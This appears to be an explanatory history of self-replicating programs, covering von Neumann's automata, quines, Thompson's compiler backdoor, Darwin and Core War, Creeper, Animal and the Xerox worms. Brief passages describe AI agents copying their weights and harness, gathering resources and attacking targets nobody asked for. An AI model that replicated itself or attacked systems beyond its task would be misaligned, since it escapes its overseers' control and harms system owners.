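# Malicious software as a thought experiment: from Core War to autonomous AI attack agents

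## How a program copies itself, and what viruses, worms and agents are

A self-replicating program produces a working copy of itself when it runs. Such programs appeared first in mathematics, fiction and games, then in small experiments, and later on real networks, where many were malware, which is software meant to harm, spy on or take over computers against their owners' wishes. The history runs from Darwin, a game that programmers at Bell Labs played in 1961, to the worms and AI agents of 2026. Many of the people who first thought about hostile programs did not want to release one, and instead reasoned on paper or built a small version in a closed environment and watched it.

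### The machine that needs its own plan

A machine needs a plan of whatever it builds, so to copy itself it needs a plan of itself. But the plan is part of the machine, so it must include a plan of the plan, which must include another, and so on without end.

The mathematician John von Neumann set out a puzzle about whether machines can reproduce, and its answer, in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He lectured on the subject in September 1948 and December 1949 and wrote a longer manuscript in 1952 and 1953. After he died in 1957, Arthur Burks edited and completed the papers. The lectures start from two observations that seem equally obvious but contradict each other. Living things make others like themselves, and over many generations more elaborate ones. A machine tool, however, is more complicated than the parts it makes, because it has to hold a full description of each part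 and rules for making it. On that evidence, complexity should fall with every generation, and no machine could make its equal.

The later manuscript quantifies the difficulty. In it, a machine is a pattern of cells on an infinite square grid, and each cell is in one of 29 states. The plan is a row of cells that lists the state of every cell in the machine. A machine that fits into a rectangle of α by β cells has at most αβ cells. Its plan needs one entry for each of those cells, six more numbers for size and position, and a punctuation mark after every entry. That takes at least 2αβ + 12 cells, so the plan is more than twice as big as the machine that is supposed to contain it.

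Von Neumann's way out was to leave the plan out of the plan. The plan describes only the machinery, and a separate device duplicates the plan without interpreting it. The design has three parts:

- A, a builder, takes the description of any machine and builds that machine from loose parts.
- B, a copier, takes any description and duplicates it.
- C, a controller, switches on B and then A, ties the new machine to a fresh copy of the description, and cuts the pair loose.

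Let φ(X) denote the description of a machine X. Given φ(X), the three parts together produce X + φ(X), for any X. If X is A + B + C, the system (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) produces another (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C), so the machine has reproduced. Burks noted that if B makes only two copies of the description, A uses up one and the offspring gets the other, leaving the parent with none. With a third copy, both machines are complete.

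None of A, B and C can reproduce alone. They work for every X, so a designer can specify them fully before deciding to feed them their own description. This answers the objection that the design is circular, which von Neumann took seriously.

A self-copying machine uses one description twice, once as instructions for the builder and once as plain data for the copier. *From Idea to Reality* identifies this double use as the step that stops the endless regress. It compares the machine to a vast Lego kit that can read, follow and copy its own instruction manual, which is also made of Lego.

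Von Neumann had the copier work from a description of the machine because a description stays the same while it is being read. To examine the machine itself, the copier would have to prod each part and see how it reacts, and prodding a working machine changes it. He also suspected that a machine that worked out its own description by inspecting itself would run into logical paradoxes.

The design can include a fourth part, D, which can be any machine. A system that carries the description φ(A + B + C + D) makes a new D each time it reproduces. In malware, the counterpart of D is the payload, the part of a malicious program that does something other than spread. The design also allows for mutation. A random change in the description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile, but a change in the description of D passes to every later generation without stopping reproduction. Von Neumann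 wanted the definition of self-reproduction to require heritable change, because otherwise a growing crystal would qualify.

He also noticed that reproduction in the grid needs undisturbed surroundings. When a spreading population meets other active machines, unpredictable malfunctions follow. He thought these conflicts might drive evolution inside the model. Core War, a game in which programs fight in a simulated memory, is built on the same kind of conflict.

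The proof deals with logic and leaves out much that a physical machine would need. In the version with loose parts, an unlimited supply of them floats around the machine. *From Idea to Reality* points out that the design has no source of energy and no means of repair. The design was also far too big to run at the time. One machine with its description takes up roughly 200,000 cells, and the first computer implementation, which was somewhat simplified, came only in 1995.

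### A two-line program that prints itself

Software makes the same idea much easier to try. Ken Thompson, in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), recalled that students used to compete to write the shortest program whose output was an exact copy of its own source code, the text that a programmer writes. Programmers now call such a program a quine. The University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem* lecture notes give one in the language Python:

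```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a piece of text under the name `s`. In that text, `%r` is a slot that Python fills with a text in quotation marks, `\n` is a line break, and `%%` comes out as a single `%`.

The second line fills the slot and prints the result. In `s % s`, the `s` on the left is the pattern and the `s` on the right is the text that goes in the slot, so the text is inserted into itself. The result starts with `s = ` and the whole stored text in quotation marks, which together copy the first line. The rest is a line break and `print(s % s)`, which is the second line, so the program prints all of its own code without reading its own file.

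The stored text is φ, and the second line acts as both builder and copier. Lecture slides from UMass give an English version that anyone can carry out with a pencil. It consists of the sentence "Print two copies of the following, the second one in quotes:" followed by the same sentence in quotes.

The general result is Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938. In the version given in notes from the University of Toronto, for any computation t that takes a program's text and an input x, there is a program R whose result on x is t(⟨R⟩, x), where ⟨R⟩ is R's own text. Any program can therefore work as if it had its own description "for free", as Fenner (2024) puts it.

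Thompson pointed out that these programs can carry any amount of "excess baggage", which they copy along with everything else. In the 1984 example the baggage was a harmless comment, but it could equally have been von Neumann's D.

Most real self-replicating programs simply copy their own bytes from a file or from memory. An ordinary computer can execute those bytes and can also copy them like any other data. Quine writers regard reading one's own file as cheating, but it is the obvious method for someone who wants a program to spread. It still relies on using the same bytes both as instructions and as data, because the file doesn't change while the computer reads it. The hard part is getting the copy onto another machine and making it run there.

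### Viruses, worms and agents

Viruses and worms differ in how they solve that problem. IEEE draws the line at the carrier: a virus has to attach itself to an existing program or file in order to travel, while a worm runs on its own. The official US definition, which the IADC Lexicon's *Worm* entry reproduces, is a "self-replicating, self-propagating, self-contained program" that spreads over a network. A 1996 report from CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, added that worms need no human help once someone has started them. Usage is looser than that. TechTarget, which quotes the CERT definition, also describes worms that arrive as an innocent-looking file and wait for a click. (Fred Cohen gave "virus" a formal mathematical definition in the 1980s.)

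| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Virus | Code that spreads by inserting copies of itself into other programs or disks | Code that adds itself to every program on a floppy disk |
| Worm | A standalone program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network | A program that finds the other machines in an office and starts a copy on each |
| Trojan horse | A program with a hidden function that its user did not ask for; it need not copy itself | A free game that also records passwords |
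| Payload | The part of a malicious program that does something other than spread | The lines that delete files on a certain date |
| Vulnerability | A flaw that lets an outsider take control of a system | A server that mistakes part of an incoming message for a command |
| Exploit | The method that uses the flaw | A message with a command in that part |
| Containment | Measures that keep an experimental program from reaching machines outside the experiment | A test computer with no network connection |
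| Doubling time | The time in which the number of infected machines or running copies doubles | One hour, if 500 infected machines become 1,000 in an hour |
| Language model | A program that has learned from a large body of text to continue a text piece by piece | The model behind a chatbot |
| Weights | The numbers that make up a trained AI model | A set of files, often many gigabytes in size |
| Open-weight model | A model whose weights anyone can download and run | A model that a student runs on a laptop |
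| Harness | The software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions | A program that passes the model's commands to a computer and sends back the results |
| AI agent | A language model joined to software that lets it run commands and act over many steps | A coding assistant that edits a file, runs the tests and tries again when they fail |
| Autonomous attack agent | A program that chooses and carries out steps against a target without a person directing each step | An agent that searches a network for a weak machine and breaks into it |

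These categories overlap. A worm may use an exploit to get in and then only spread, without carrying a payload, though it can still clog a network. An AI agent does not have to copy itself. If it does, it has more to move than a worm, because it needs its model's weights as well as its harness. Many agents instead send their requests over the internet to a model on a company's computers. Such an agent can copy its harness to a new machine, but the copy stops working when the company closes the account.

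### Thought experiments, on paper and in miniature

A self-replicating program is hard to test because, once released, it needs nothing further from its author, who may be unable to recall it. One alternative is to study it on paper. Von Neumann spoke of "paper automata", machines that exist only as a finite list of logical axioms, and preferred them to living things because their designer knows them completely. Researchers can then work out what is possible in principle before anyone builds anything.

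Another response is to build such a program without releasing it. Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, did this with a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. He first changed the compiler so that it added an extra password to Unix's login program whenever it translated that program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have spotted this change, so he made a second one, which had the compiler recognise when it was translating a new version of itself and insert both changes again. Thompson could then restore the clean source code. The Trojan horse remained only in the translated compiler, and a self-reproducing program of the kind students write as an exercise copied it from each version to the next.

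The lecture presents this as a demonstration and concludes that nobody can fully trust code they did not write themselves. But the code had also run outside Thompson's hands. research!rsc's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) reconstructs the episode from Thompson's original files, which date from 1975 and consist of 99 lines of code and a 20-line script. Thompson arranged for one other group, known as PWB, to take the altered compiler, "in a very controlled sense", and watched whether they would find the change. A bug added one stray byte each time the compiler compiled itself, and the group noticed that it was growing. They eventually broke the chain of copying and had a clean compiler again, apparently without understanding what had been wrong with theirs.

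According to a rumour in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, the altered login program reached another company. Thompson denied it, and an analysis on research!rsc showed that the story's technical details do not match the code. This evidence suggests that the program stayed contained. But the copying program had an unintended fault, and the people who received it had not agreed to take part, so the term "thought experiment" already covers more than an argument on paper.

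### Four questions for every case

A game from 1961 and an AI agent from 2026 have little code in common, but the same four questions apply to both.

A program copies itself only if the copy can make copies in turn. Copying may also depend on other software or on people. The Python program needs a Python interpreter and someone to run its output, and Thompson's compiler reproduced only when somebody used it to compile a compiler.

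**Does it gain resources?** Von Neumann's machine had free parts all around it. A real program needs a computer with enough processor time and memory, and an AI agent may also need accounts, money or access to a model. A program gains much less by filling one computer with copies of itself than by taking over a second computer.

A program can adapt in two different ways. Its copies can vary at random, as von Neumann's mutations allow, so that those that spread better become more common. A single copy can also try something else when it meets an obstacle, as an agent does when a command fails. Researchers who test AI models for "autonomous replication and adaptation" mean this second kind of adaptation, along with the ability to copy themselves and gather resources.

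Thompson chose both the goal of his attack and its target, the one program that his compiler would sabotage. The author of a worm usually chooses the goal and writes a rule for finding victims, but never sees the resulting list. With an AI agent, a person may supply only a broad goal and leave the agent to pick the targets and the method. In some cases, nobody asked for an attack at all.

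## Darwin and Core War: programs that fight in a closed memory

In Darwin and Core War, players write programs, load them into one block of computer memory and then watch without intervening. The programs copy themselves and destroy one another within a fixed range of memory addresses. Programmers at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, played Darwin for a few weeks in 1961. Core War appeared in 1984 and still has players.

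### Darwin, August 1961

The players' own account of Darwin is a letter from Bell Labs, *Darwin, a Game of Survival of the Fittest among Programs* (1971), which Douglas McIlroy, Robert Morris and Victor Vyssotsky wrote to the journal *Software: Practice and Experience*. The journal drew on it for a 1972 article about the game. According to the letter, Vyssotsky invented Darwin and proposed it one day in August 1961, and McIlroy wrote the umpire, the program that controlled the game, that same night. A couple of weeks later Morris, whose son wrote the internet worm of 1988, produced the program that ended play. Some accounts instead credit McIlroy with inventing the game and writing its unbeatable program, perhaps because one of his programs was almost impossible to kill, though it won only a few rounds.

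The game ran on an IBM 7090, a room-sized mainframe, in a stretch of memory called the arena, usually 10,000 locations long. All of one player's programs formed a species, and the umpire scattered copies of each species at random. One program ran at a time, and it could make three requests of the umpire:

- **Probe** an address, to learn which species occupied it and where the free space around it began and ended.
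- **Kill** the program at an address.
- **Claim** free space for a new copy of itself.

A program had to probe an address before it could kill a program or claim space there. Probing was dangerous because each species had up to 20 protected cells, in positions its author chose. A program that probed a protected cell immediately lost control of the computer to the program it had probed.

The smallest program that could search, kill and reproduce took about 30 instructions. Reproduction was awkward because a copy of a 7090 program did not work in a new place until the program had corrected the addresses inside the copy. Vyssotsky found a five-instruction loop that moved the code and corrected its addresses, and everyone adopted it.

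McIlroy's hardy program was 15 cells long. It could probe and kill, but *Darwin*, a history of the game on the Core War UK site, notes that it could not reproduce. Because the rules allowed 20 protected cells, McIlroy could protect the whole program, so the players lowered the limit.

Morris's program took up 44 cells. It first found the end of a free space, where another program began. Then it picked a small number and probed that many cells into its neighbour. If the probe succeeded, it killed the neighbour and used the same number on the next one. If it hit a protected cell, it lost control and switched to a different number when it next ran. All members of a species had their protected cells in the same positions, so a number that worked on one worked on all of them, and a crowded enemy was easier to destroy than a sparse one. New copies inherited a number that had already succeeded.

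Nobody found a way to counter it under the existing rules. When the players set several of Morris's species with different patterns of protection against each other, the populations rose and fell in turn. If species A grew by displacing B, it became vulnerable to C.

Darwin's programs ran directly on the 7090, and only the rules forbade them to write outside their own cells without notifying the umpire. The players enforced this by sharing all their programs after each game. The Bell Labs letter describes an alternative in which the umpire would read and carry out each instruction itself. That would have guaranteed that programs followed the rules, but the players estimated that running programs directly made the game 20 or 30 times faster.

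### The rules of Core War

Core War takes the slower and safer approach. A. K. Dewdney, a computer scientist at the University of Western Ontario, developed it with a student, David Jones, and introduced it in *Scientific American* in May 1984. The idea came from a half-true story about two programs, Creeper and Reaper, that fought over a company's computers. "Core" is an old word for a computer's main memory, which engineers once built from tiny magnetic rings.

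Core War players write battle programs, or warriors, in a small language called Redcode, and a simulator called MARS runs them. The memory is a circular array of 8,000 addresses, so address 7,999 is followed by address 0. MARS places two programs at random, at least 1,000 addresses apart, and alternates between them, executing one instruction at a time. A program loses when MARS cannot execute its next instruction. If both are still running at the time limit, the battle is a draw.

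Five instructions are enough to follow most battles:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| DAT | Holds a number; a program that tries to execute it loses |
| MOV A B | Copies the contents of A to B, erasing what was there |
| ADD A B | Adds A to the number at B |
| JMP A | Continues the program at A |
| SPL A | Continues at A and at the next instruction as well (added in 1985) |

In these instructions, a number with no prefix is a distance, so JMP -2 means "go back two addresses from here". The prefix # marks a value to be used as it is. With the prefix @, the number is the distance to a cell that holds a second distance, which MARS counts from that cell. Since every address is relative, a warrior cannot find out where it is in the array. A Redcode program also works the same anywhere, so it can copy itself without the corrections that Darwin's programs needed.

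### Dwarf, step by step

Dewdney called Dwarf "very stupid" but "very dangerous". It has one cell of data and three instructions, shown here at addresses 1 to 4:

```
1   DAT -1
2   ADD #5 -1
3   MOV #0 @-2
4   JMP -2
```

Execution begins at address 2. The ADD instruction adds 5 to the cell before it, which changes from −1 to 4. The MOV instruction reads the 4 from two cells back, counts four places on from address 1 and puts a zero at address 5. JMP returns to address 2. On the second round, the data cell becomes 9 and the zero goes to address 10. Later rounds put zeros at 15, 20 and so on. MARS treats a zero as a DAT, so overwriting an enemy instruction with a zero is fatal when the enemy program reaches it.

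After 7,995, Dwarf's 1,600th zero lands on 8,000, which is address 0, and the next lands on 5 again. Because 5 divides 8,000, every pass strikes the same addresses, and Dwarf never hits itself because it fits exactly into the four-cell gap between two of them. Any stationary program longer than four instructions will be hit.

With a step of 3, Dwarf would overwrite its own code. The data cell would go from −1 to 2, and the first zero would land on address 3, which holds Dwarf's MOV instruction. Dwarf would then execute the JMP and lose two turns later. Changing the starting value so that the first zero lands on address 5 only postpones this. The zeros would then land on 5, 8, 11 and eventually 7,997, 8,000 and 8,003. Address 8,003 wraps around to 3, so the 2,667th zero would overwrite the MOV. Because 3 and 8,000 have no common factor, the zeros would land on different addresses on each lap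 until they had covered the whole array. Steven Morrell's *My First Corewar Book* (1994) presents a later Dwarf with a step of 4, which is safe for the same reason as 5.

When two Dwarfs fight, Dewdney reported, each wins 30 percent of the battles and 40 percent are draws. These figures follow from how the programs line up. Take the distance from the first Dwarf to the second and divide it by 5. The remainder decides which cells the zeros strike:

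| Remainder | First Dwarf's zeros strike | Second Dwarf's zeros strike | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing | Draw |
| 1 | The second's JMP | The first's data cell | First wins, or draw |
| 2 | The second's MOV | The first's ADD | Whichever strikes first wins |
| 3 | The second's ADD | The first's MOV | Whichever strikes first wins |
| 4 | The second's data cell | The first's JMP | Second wins, or draw |

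A zero that lands in a Dwarf's data cell resets the count to 0 instead of −1. The Dwarf survives, but all its later zeros shift by one address and never hit the opponent. With remainders 1 and 4, half the battles therefore end in a win and half in a draw. The five remainders are equally likely, so draws make up 1/5 + 2/5 × 1/2 = 2/5 of the total, and each side wins half of the rest.

### Moving, watching and repairing

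Imp, the simplest warrior, is a single instruction, MOV 0 1. It copies itself to the next address, which MARS will execute on Imp's next turn, so it travels round the array leaving a trail of copies. It is about as short as a self-replicating program can be. Its one cell serves as both instruction and data, like the description in von Neumann's machine.

Dwarf's barrage gains two addresses on Imp with each shot, so it either hits the instruction Imp is about to execute or jumps over it, depending on where the two programs started. If Imp reaches Dwarf first, it usually overwrites Dwarf's code. Dwarf's next jump then lands on a MOV 0 1, which turns Dwarf into a second Imp following the first. Neither can catch the other, so the battle is a draw.

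Larger programs could move to avoid attack. Gemini, which Dewdney offered as a component for other warriors, copies itself 100 addresses ahead and continues from the new copy. Two data cells keep track of the next instruction to copy and its destination. By the time the loop copies the destination cell, the cell's value has already risen from 99 to 100, so Gemini needs an extra instruction to correct the copy. This is a small example of the problem that von Neumann avoided by giving his self-reproducing machine a separate description of itself to copy.

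Raidar used the same copying method with a warning system. It kept a "picket" of 100 addresses filled with ones on each side, separated from the program by 100 empty addresses. It alternated between bombing distant memory and checking the pickets for changes, so it could detect an attack without having to identify the attacker. If a picket had changed, Raidar copied itself beyond it, restored the ones, built a new picket on its open side and went back to bombing.

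Jones's Scanner stayed in one place and repaired itself. It held two copies of its code and ran one, which compared the other with itself and replaced any instruction that differed. Then the copies swapped roles. The repair worked only if the running copy was undamaged. Scanner could survive Dwarf or Imp only if the attack came from the right direction, and it had no weapons. Jones was working on a version with three copies.

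These defences only check whether a number has changed, so they need no model of the opponent. Dewdney had hoped for programs that would seek out the enemy and concentrate their fire, but that could not happen as long as stray bombs killed most warriors early.

### Why multiplying does not bring more turns

Under the 1984 rules, each side had only one point of execution. Gemini could leave any number of copies behind, but at most one could run at a time. *A Core War bestiary of viruses, worms and other threats* (Dewdney, 1985) added SPL, the split instruction, which many readers had suggested in some form. After a split, a side has two streams of execution, later called processes, and can split again. It loses only when all its processes have stopped.

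Dewdney had MARS alternate between the players, however many programs each was running. If one player has programs A1 to A3 and the other has B1 and B2, the order is A1, B1, A2, B2, A3, B1 and so on. Each side gets half of all turns, and each of a side's *n* programs runs on every *n*th turn of that side. If MARS had instead run all of A's programs and then all of B's, the player with more programs would have had more turns, and the contest would have depended on whose programs multiplied fastest.

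Imp Gun is a three-instruction program that releases Imps without end. Imp Pit has two instructions and repeatedly writes a zero to the cell just before itself. It can hold off many Imps because an attacker with *n* Imps needs *n* turns to move them all one step, and only one of them can arrive at the cell in front of the pit. Dewdney notes in *A program called MICE nibbles its way to victory* (1987) that 1,000 Imps each move 1,000 times slower than a single Imp.

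A warrior still benefits from copying itself, because the enemy has to stop every process, and each one it stops leaves more turns for the others. Copying can therefore give a warrior more memory and resilience, but it never adds processor time.

Dewdney also tried to protect programs from stray hits. An instruction called PCT would have blocked the next attempt to change a chosen address. Two readers independently found a way to attack with it, using a variant of Dwarf that protected the zeros it wrote. An enemy copying itself across one of these zeros would fail to overwrite it and later try to execute it. Dewdney shelved PCT, mainly to keep the game simple.

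### MICE and the 1986 tournament

The first international tournament took place at the Computer Museum in Boston on 12 and 13 September 1986. Seventeen authors from four countries entered 31 programs, but only 27 would assemble. MICE, by Chip Wendell of Rochester, New York, won.

MICE has eight instructions. A two-instruction loop copies the program, last instruction first, to a location about 833 addresses away. An SPL instruction then starts the copy running while the original makes another, and each copy does the same. MICE also checks whether its first cell still holds a zero. If an Imp has overwritten that cell, the damaged copy executes a DAT instruction and stops. Without this check, the copy might become an Imp itself and keep using up its side's turns.

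MICE won narrowly. In the final round it fought four battles against CHANG1, a program that combined spaced bombs with an Imp factory, and all four were draws. Dewdney described one in which bombs and Imps destroyed many copies of MICE, but new copies kept landing on the Imps, and one finally landed on CHANG1's main program. By then CHANG1 had enough Imps loose to last until time ran out. Another of Wendell's programs, MIDGET, also drew with CHANG1, and MICE took first place by beating MIDGET.

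The tournament is weak evidence that copying is the best strategy. In *corewar history*, a message for the game's twentieth anniversary, Wendell recalled that players had worked in almost complete isolation and that, before the tournament, Wendell had seen only two warriors by other people, Imp and Dwarf. MICE was the only entry that reproduced without limit, so probably nobody had prepared for a program like it. Wendell thought MICE would have no chance against modern warriors.

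According to the letter announcing the results, which Wendell reproduced, the organisers saved time by running the first round in an array of only 2,000 addresses. Some programs written for a larger array did badly, and some destroyed themselves. Their authors could not intervene once a battle had begun.

### Bombers, scanners and replicators

Three main types of warrior emerged as players began to study each other's code. Players call them stone, scissors and paper because each usually beats one of the others and loses to the third. Corewar Docs' *Strategies* explains these matchups.

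A bomber, such as Dwarf, drops bombs at regular intervals in memory without checking what is there. A scanner searches memory for enemy code and attacks only where it finds something. (Jones's program named Scanner was different, since it inspected itself.) Bombers beat scanners because scanners tend to be long, which makes them easy to hit, and their searches also pick up the bombs all over memory as if they were enemy code.

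**Scanners beat replicators.** A replicator such as MICE fills memory with running copies of itself, so a scanner soon finds one. The scanner then writes SPL instructions there instead of zeros. These make the victim's processes split repeatedly into new ones that do nothing useful. Because all of a program's processes share its turns, the working copies slow almost to a halt, and the scanner can then wipe memory with DATs.

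Replicators beat bombers because a bomber destroys a replicator's copies one at a time, and each loss makes the remaining copies run faster. Eventually one of them overwrites the bomber.

The cycle is only a tendency, and players have found ways round it. Morrell describes a bomber by W. Mintardjo that covers memory first with SPLs and then with DATs, which gave bombers a way to counter replicators. *Strategy*, a players' guide on the Core War UK site, counts pairings of a bomber with Imps among the most successful warriors of all time. According to the same site's *What is Core War?*, one of these, Monster_Human_Grunt, entered a permanent online ranking in January 2006 and survived 2,289 challenges before it dropped out in 2023.

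The guide also lists programs that choose their strategy based on the results of earlier rounds, an adaptation that Dewdney's rules did not provide for. A stranger technique is the "handshake", in which a warrior detects that it is fighting a copy of itself. One copy then terminates itself so that the other wins every round, which raises the author's score without making the program fight any better.

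In 1987 Dewdney expected future warriors to be longer and far more robust, and to gather intelligence and lay false trails. Much of that came true. Scanners gather information, and many warriors copy themselves to a new location and leave the old code behind as a decoy. But size remained a handicap. Morrell noted that players who tried to write intelligent warriors were frustrated when they lost to small, fast bombers. *Steal This Article!*, an introduction to the game, includes a five-line scanner that once led its rivals by 20 points. A cleverer program uses more turns deciding what to do and occupies more cells that an opponent can hit, and a blind search soon covers a small array.

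Players held four Core War tournaments in Cambridge, England, in November 2026. *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark that tests language models' programming skill, includes the game as one of its arenas, and *Digital Red Queen* (2026) uses language models to evolve new warriors.

### A battle without an owner or a victim

Redcode has no instruction for reading a file, sending a message or reaching an address outside the array. Even a program that fills all 8,000 cells does no harm to the computer running it. This containment depends on MARS carrying out instructions correctly, whereas Darwin relied on the honesty of the players.

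The same design removes most of what makes a program dangerous elsewhere. MARS loads each warrior and guarantees it half the turns, so a warrior never has to get onto a second machine and make its code run there. Nobody else is using the memory, so there is no owner who might lose work, notice that the computer is slow, switch it off or repair the flaw that let the program in. Both authors have agreed to play, and they can lose only the match.

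Control over a running program is closer to the real case. The author chooses the rule of attack, and the program then applies it to whatever it meets. The kill request in Darwin worked on any program, including members of the killer's own species. When SPL allowed many programs to run on one side, Dewdney pointed out that nothing stopped them from attacking each other and that they would need a way to recognise their allies. A Dwarf that an Imp has overrun still counts as its author's program and takes its author's turns, but it now runs the opponent's code.

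Dewdney had presented Core War as a recreation. By March 1985 readers had sent him so many stories of self-copying programs on ordinary computers that he admitted he had not realised how serious the subject was.

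## Creeper, Animal, the Xerox worms and Elk Cloner: copying programs on real computers

Creeper and Reaper were both real programs, so the rumour that inspired Core War was closer to the truth than Dewdney believed. In the version he heard, a mischievous programmer wrote Creeper, which duplicated itself every time it ran and spread through a company's network until it crowded out useful work. Someone then wrote Reaper, which destroyed every copy of Creeper it could find and finally itself. Dewdney looked for the origin of the story in 1984 and concluded that it had mixed up the game Darwin with an experimental program at Xerox called Worm.

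### Creeper and Reaper

Bob Thomas wrote Creeper at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research company that helped build the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Thomas joined BBN in 1971 to work out what computers could do with a network. One of his projects simulated air traffic on several computers, each handling one airspace. He wanted to move an airspace to another computer while the simulation was running, and Creeper was a simpler test of the same idea.

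Thomas describes Creeper in *A Culture of Innovation*, a history of computing at BBN. The program started printing a text file on a console, stopped partway, sent itself across the network to another computer and continued printing there without missing or repeating a character. To do this, it had to carry the file and a record of how much it had already printed. Thomas later changed it so that it kept moving between computers indefinitely, picking the next one at random.

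This Creeper moved between computers without copying itself. Thomas (1974), in *Distributed Computation Research at BBN*, described it as a demonstration program that could "migrate from computer to computer" and did not mention copying. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, credited the BBN engineer Ray Tomlinson with a version that sometimes copied itself as it moved through the network. Thomas was "pretty sure" that Tomlinson had also written Reaper, and Tomlinson accepted the credit in a 2014 OSNews article, *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper*.

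By then Tomlinson could not recall exactly why copying had seemed interesting. He thought he had pictured a program that analyses data on one computer, finds related data on another and sends a copy of itself to deal with them. A faulty program of this kind might copy itself forever, and that possibility led to Reaper. Asked separately about his motive, he said it was purely the satisfaction of having done it. Reaper's task was easy because there were few computers to visit and Thomas never gave Creeper any defences.

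Tomlinson said Creeper could have visited at most 28 computers, because only that many ARPANET sites ran TENEX, the operating system it needed. The first version could reach even fewer, since Thomas counted only four TENEX machines on the network when the research began. Tomlinson called Creeper "more like an allergy test than a common cold." BBN ran it only a few times, mostly on its own computers, and the operators of the others had agreed to take part.

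The legend was right about the names, the network, the copying and the second program that hunted the first, but wrong about the mischief and the infestation. The evidence for the copying version consists of recollections, and Tomlinson had kept no code. Shoch and Hupp pieced their account together with help from people who had worked on the ARPANET, and warned that it was probably not fully accurate. Still, their paper, which also described the Xerox worms, named both programs two years before Dewdney's column.

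In the rumour, computers became clogged, and a self-copying cure finally deleted itself. These details match a story about a guessing game called Animal, but not Creeper or Darwin.

### Animal and the routine that spread it

In Animal, the player thinks of an animal and the program tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. When it guesses wrong, it asks the player for a question that would have helped. John Walker, a programmer at a large American engineering company, wrote a popular version in April 1974 for Univac mainframes. Users at other sites wanted copies, and Walker had to write each one to magnetic tape and mail it.

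To save himself the trouble, Walker wrote a routine called PERVADE in January 1975 and built it into the game, as he recalled in *The Animal Episode*. While the player answered questions, PERVADE ran in the background and examined every directory the player had permission to change. If a directory held no copy of Animal, or an older one, PERVADE put the current version there. It was designed to avoid overwriting an unrelated program with the same name.

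Some of those directories belonged to several users. When another user played the game, PERVADE could reach that person's directories as well. Eventually someone with special privileges would play, and Animal would copy itself into the system library, where everyone could run it. It did this without breaking the operating system's rules or using a vulnerability, because it ran with the permissions of each player. The players did not know it was using their permissions to copy itself, which makes Animal a Trojan horse. It was not a virus in the strict sense, because it copied itself as a separate file and did not modify other programs.

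Animal travelled between computers on the tapes that Univac sites regularly exchanged. About a week after Walker released it in San Francisco, it had reached a company machine near Washington, D.C. Few people knew that typing only a directory's name on that machine started the newest program in the directory, so engineers who expected a thermal design program got Animal, which told them to think of an animal.

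David Clark of MIT sent Dewdney a different version of these events, which appeared in the March 1985 column. Walker read it and wrote to Dewdney at once.

| | Clark's version | Walker's version |
|---|---|---|
| The computer | A very early system with no shared directories and no protection | A modern system with shared directories and protected files |
| The effect | Copies in every directory began to clog the disks | Each directory held one small copy, and the system managers were amused |
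| The cure | A new version copied itself twice per game, replaced the old one and deleted itself after a year | Colleagues proposed such a program, but nobody needed it |
| The end | The new version removed Animal from the system | A new operating system in 1976 stopped the copying by accident |

Walker had good evidence because he had written the program, and he sent Dewdney the source code and an account from the time. The claim that the copies did no harm is his own judgement, but the rule of one copy per directory makes it plausible. He had also told his colleagues why the proposed cure might fail. A program that copies itself without limit outlasts one that deletes itself on a set date, and a single old copy on an archive tape could restart the spread.

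Animal stopped spreading because of its own safety checks. The new operating system changed the format of the tables that PERVADE checked before copying anything. PERVADE could not interpret the new format, so it found no suitable directory and copied nothing. People went on playing the game for years without knowing that it had ever spread by itself. Walker had wanted managers to consider what a malicious author could have done with the same method, but almost none of them did.

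Dewdney later printed a correction that credited Walker, and introduced it by saying that the source of the rumour behind Core War "has finally been revealed". By then he seems to have thought that the story of Creeper and Reaper came from Animal.

### The Xerox worms

John Shoch and Jon Hupp wanted to use copying to put idle computers to work. At Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, more than 100 Alto computers shared a local network, and at night most of them did nothing but test their own memory. Shoch and Hupp described their experiments in *Notes on the "Worm" programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1980), the first version of which is dated May 1980.

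One of their worms was a single computation spread over several machines. The part on each machine was a segment, and every segment knew how many the worm was supposed to have. If one disappeared, the others found a replacement:

1. A segment asked another computer whether it was idle.
2. The memory test running on that computer answered that it was.
3. The segment asked the computer to restart over the network and to fetch its new program from the segment.
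4. The computer did so by the standard procedure, and received a copy of the segment.

The segment began its search at its own network address and worked upwards until a computer accepted. It could not take over a computer by force, because nothing sent over the network could restart an Alto unless the program running on it allowed this. Users could take back their machines at any time by restarting them. They also had to trust that a worm would not damage a disk left in the drive, so Shoch and Hupp left out the code needed to use a disk.

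Each segment regularly sent its status to all the others so that they could detect its loss. With *n* segments, this took *n*(*n* − 1) messages per round, or 12 for four segments and 9,900 for 100. Many worms had only three or four segments, which was enough to survive the loss of one machine. Several small worms could cooperate on a bigger job.

Shoch and Hupp built five applications:

- The Existential worm did nothing except stay alive. Its segments shut themselves down at random intervals, to give the replacement procedure more exercise.
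- The Billboard worm put a picture on screens around the building, such as a cartoon to greet people in the morning.
- The Alarm Clock worm telephoned users at a time they had chosen. Every segment kept the full list of calls, so the service did not depend on any one machine.
- An animation worm gathered computers that each drew frames of a moving three-dimensional scene, while a controlling machine assembled the results.
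- A diagnostic worm loaded a test program onto as many as 120 machines, which then exchanged messages in pairs to find faulty network connections. Afterwards the machines waited for different lengths of time before restarting, because the server that supplied their usual program could not have handled them all at once.

Early in their work, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight and found dozens of crashed machines in the morning. When they restarted the memory test on one, the worm soon took the machine over and crashed it again.

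They suspected that the program had been damaged while copying itself, so that new segments failed as they started up. Each failure left the worm one segment short, so the segments still running searched for another machine. Von Neumann had expected a random error in the copying machinery to make a machine's offspring sterile. The worm's new segments were sterile in this way, and their failure caused the worm to keep trying new machines.

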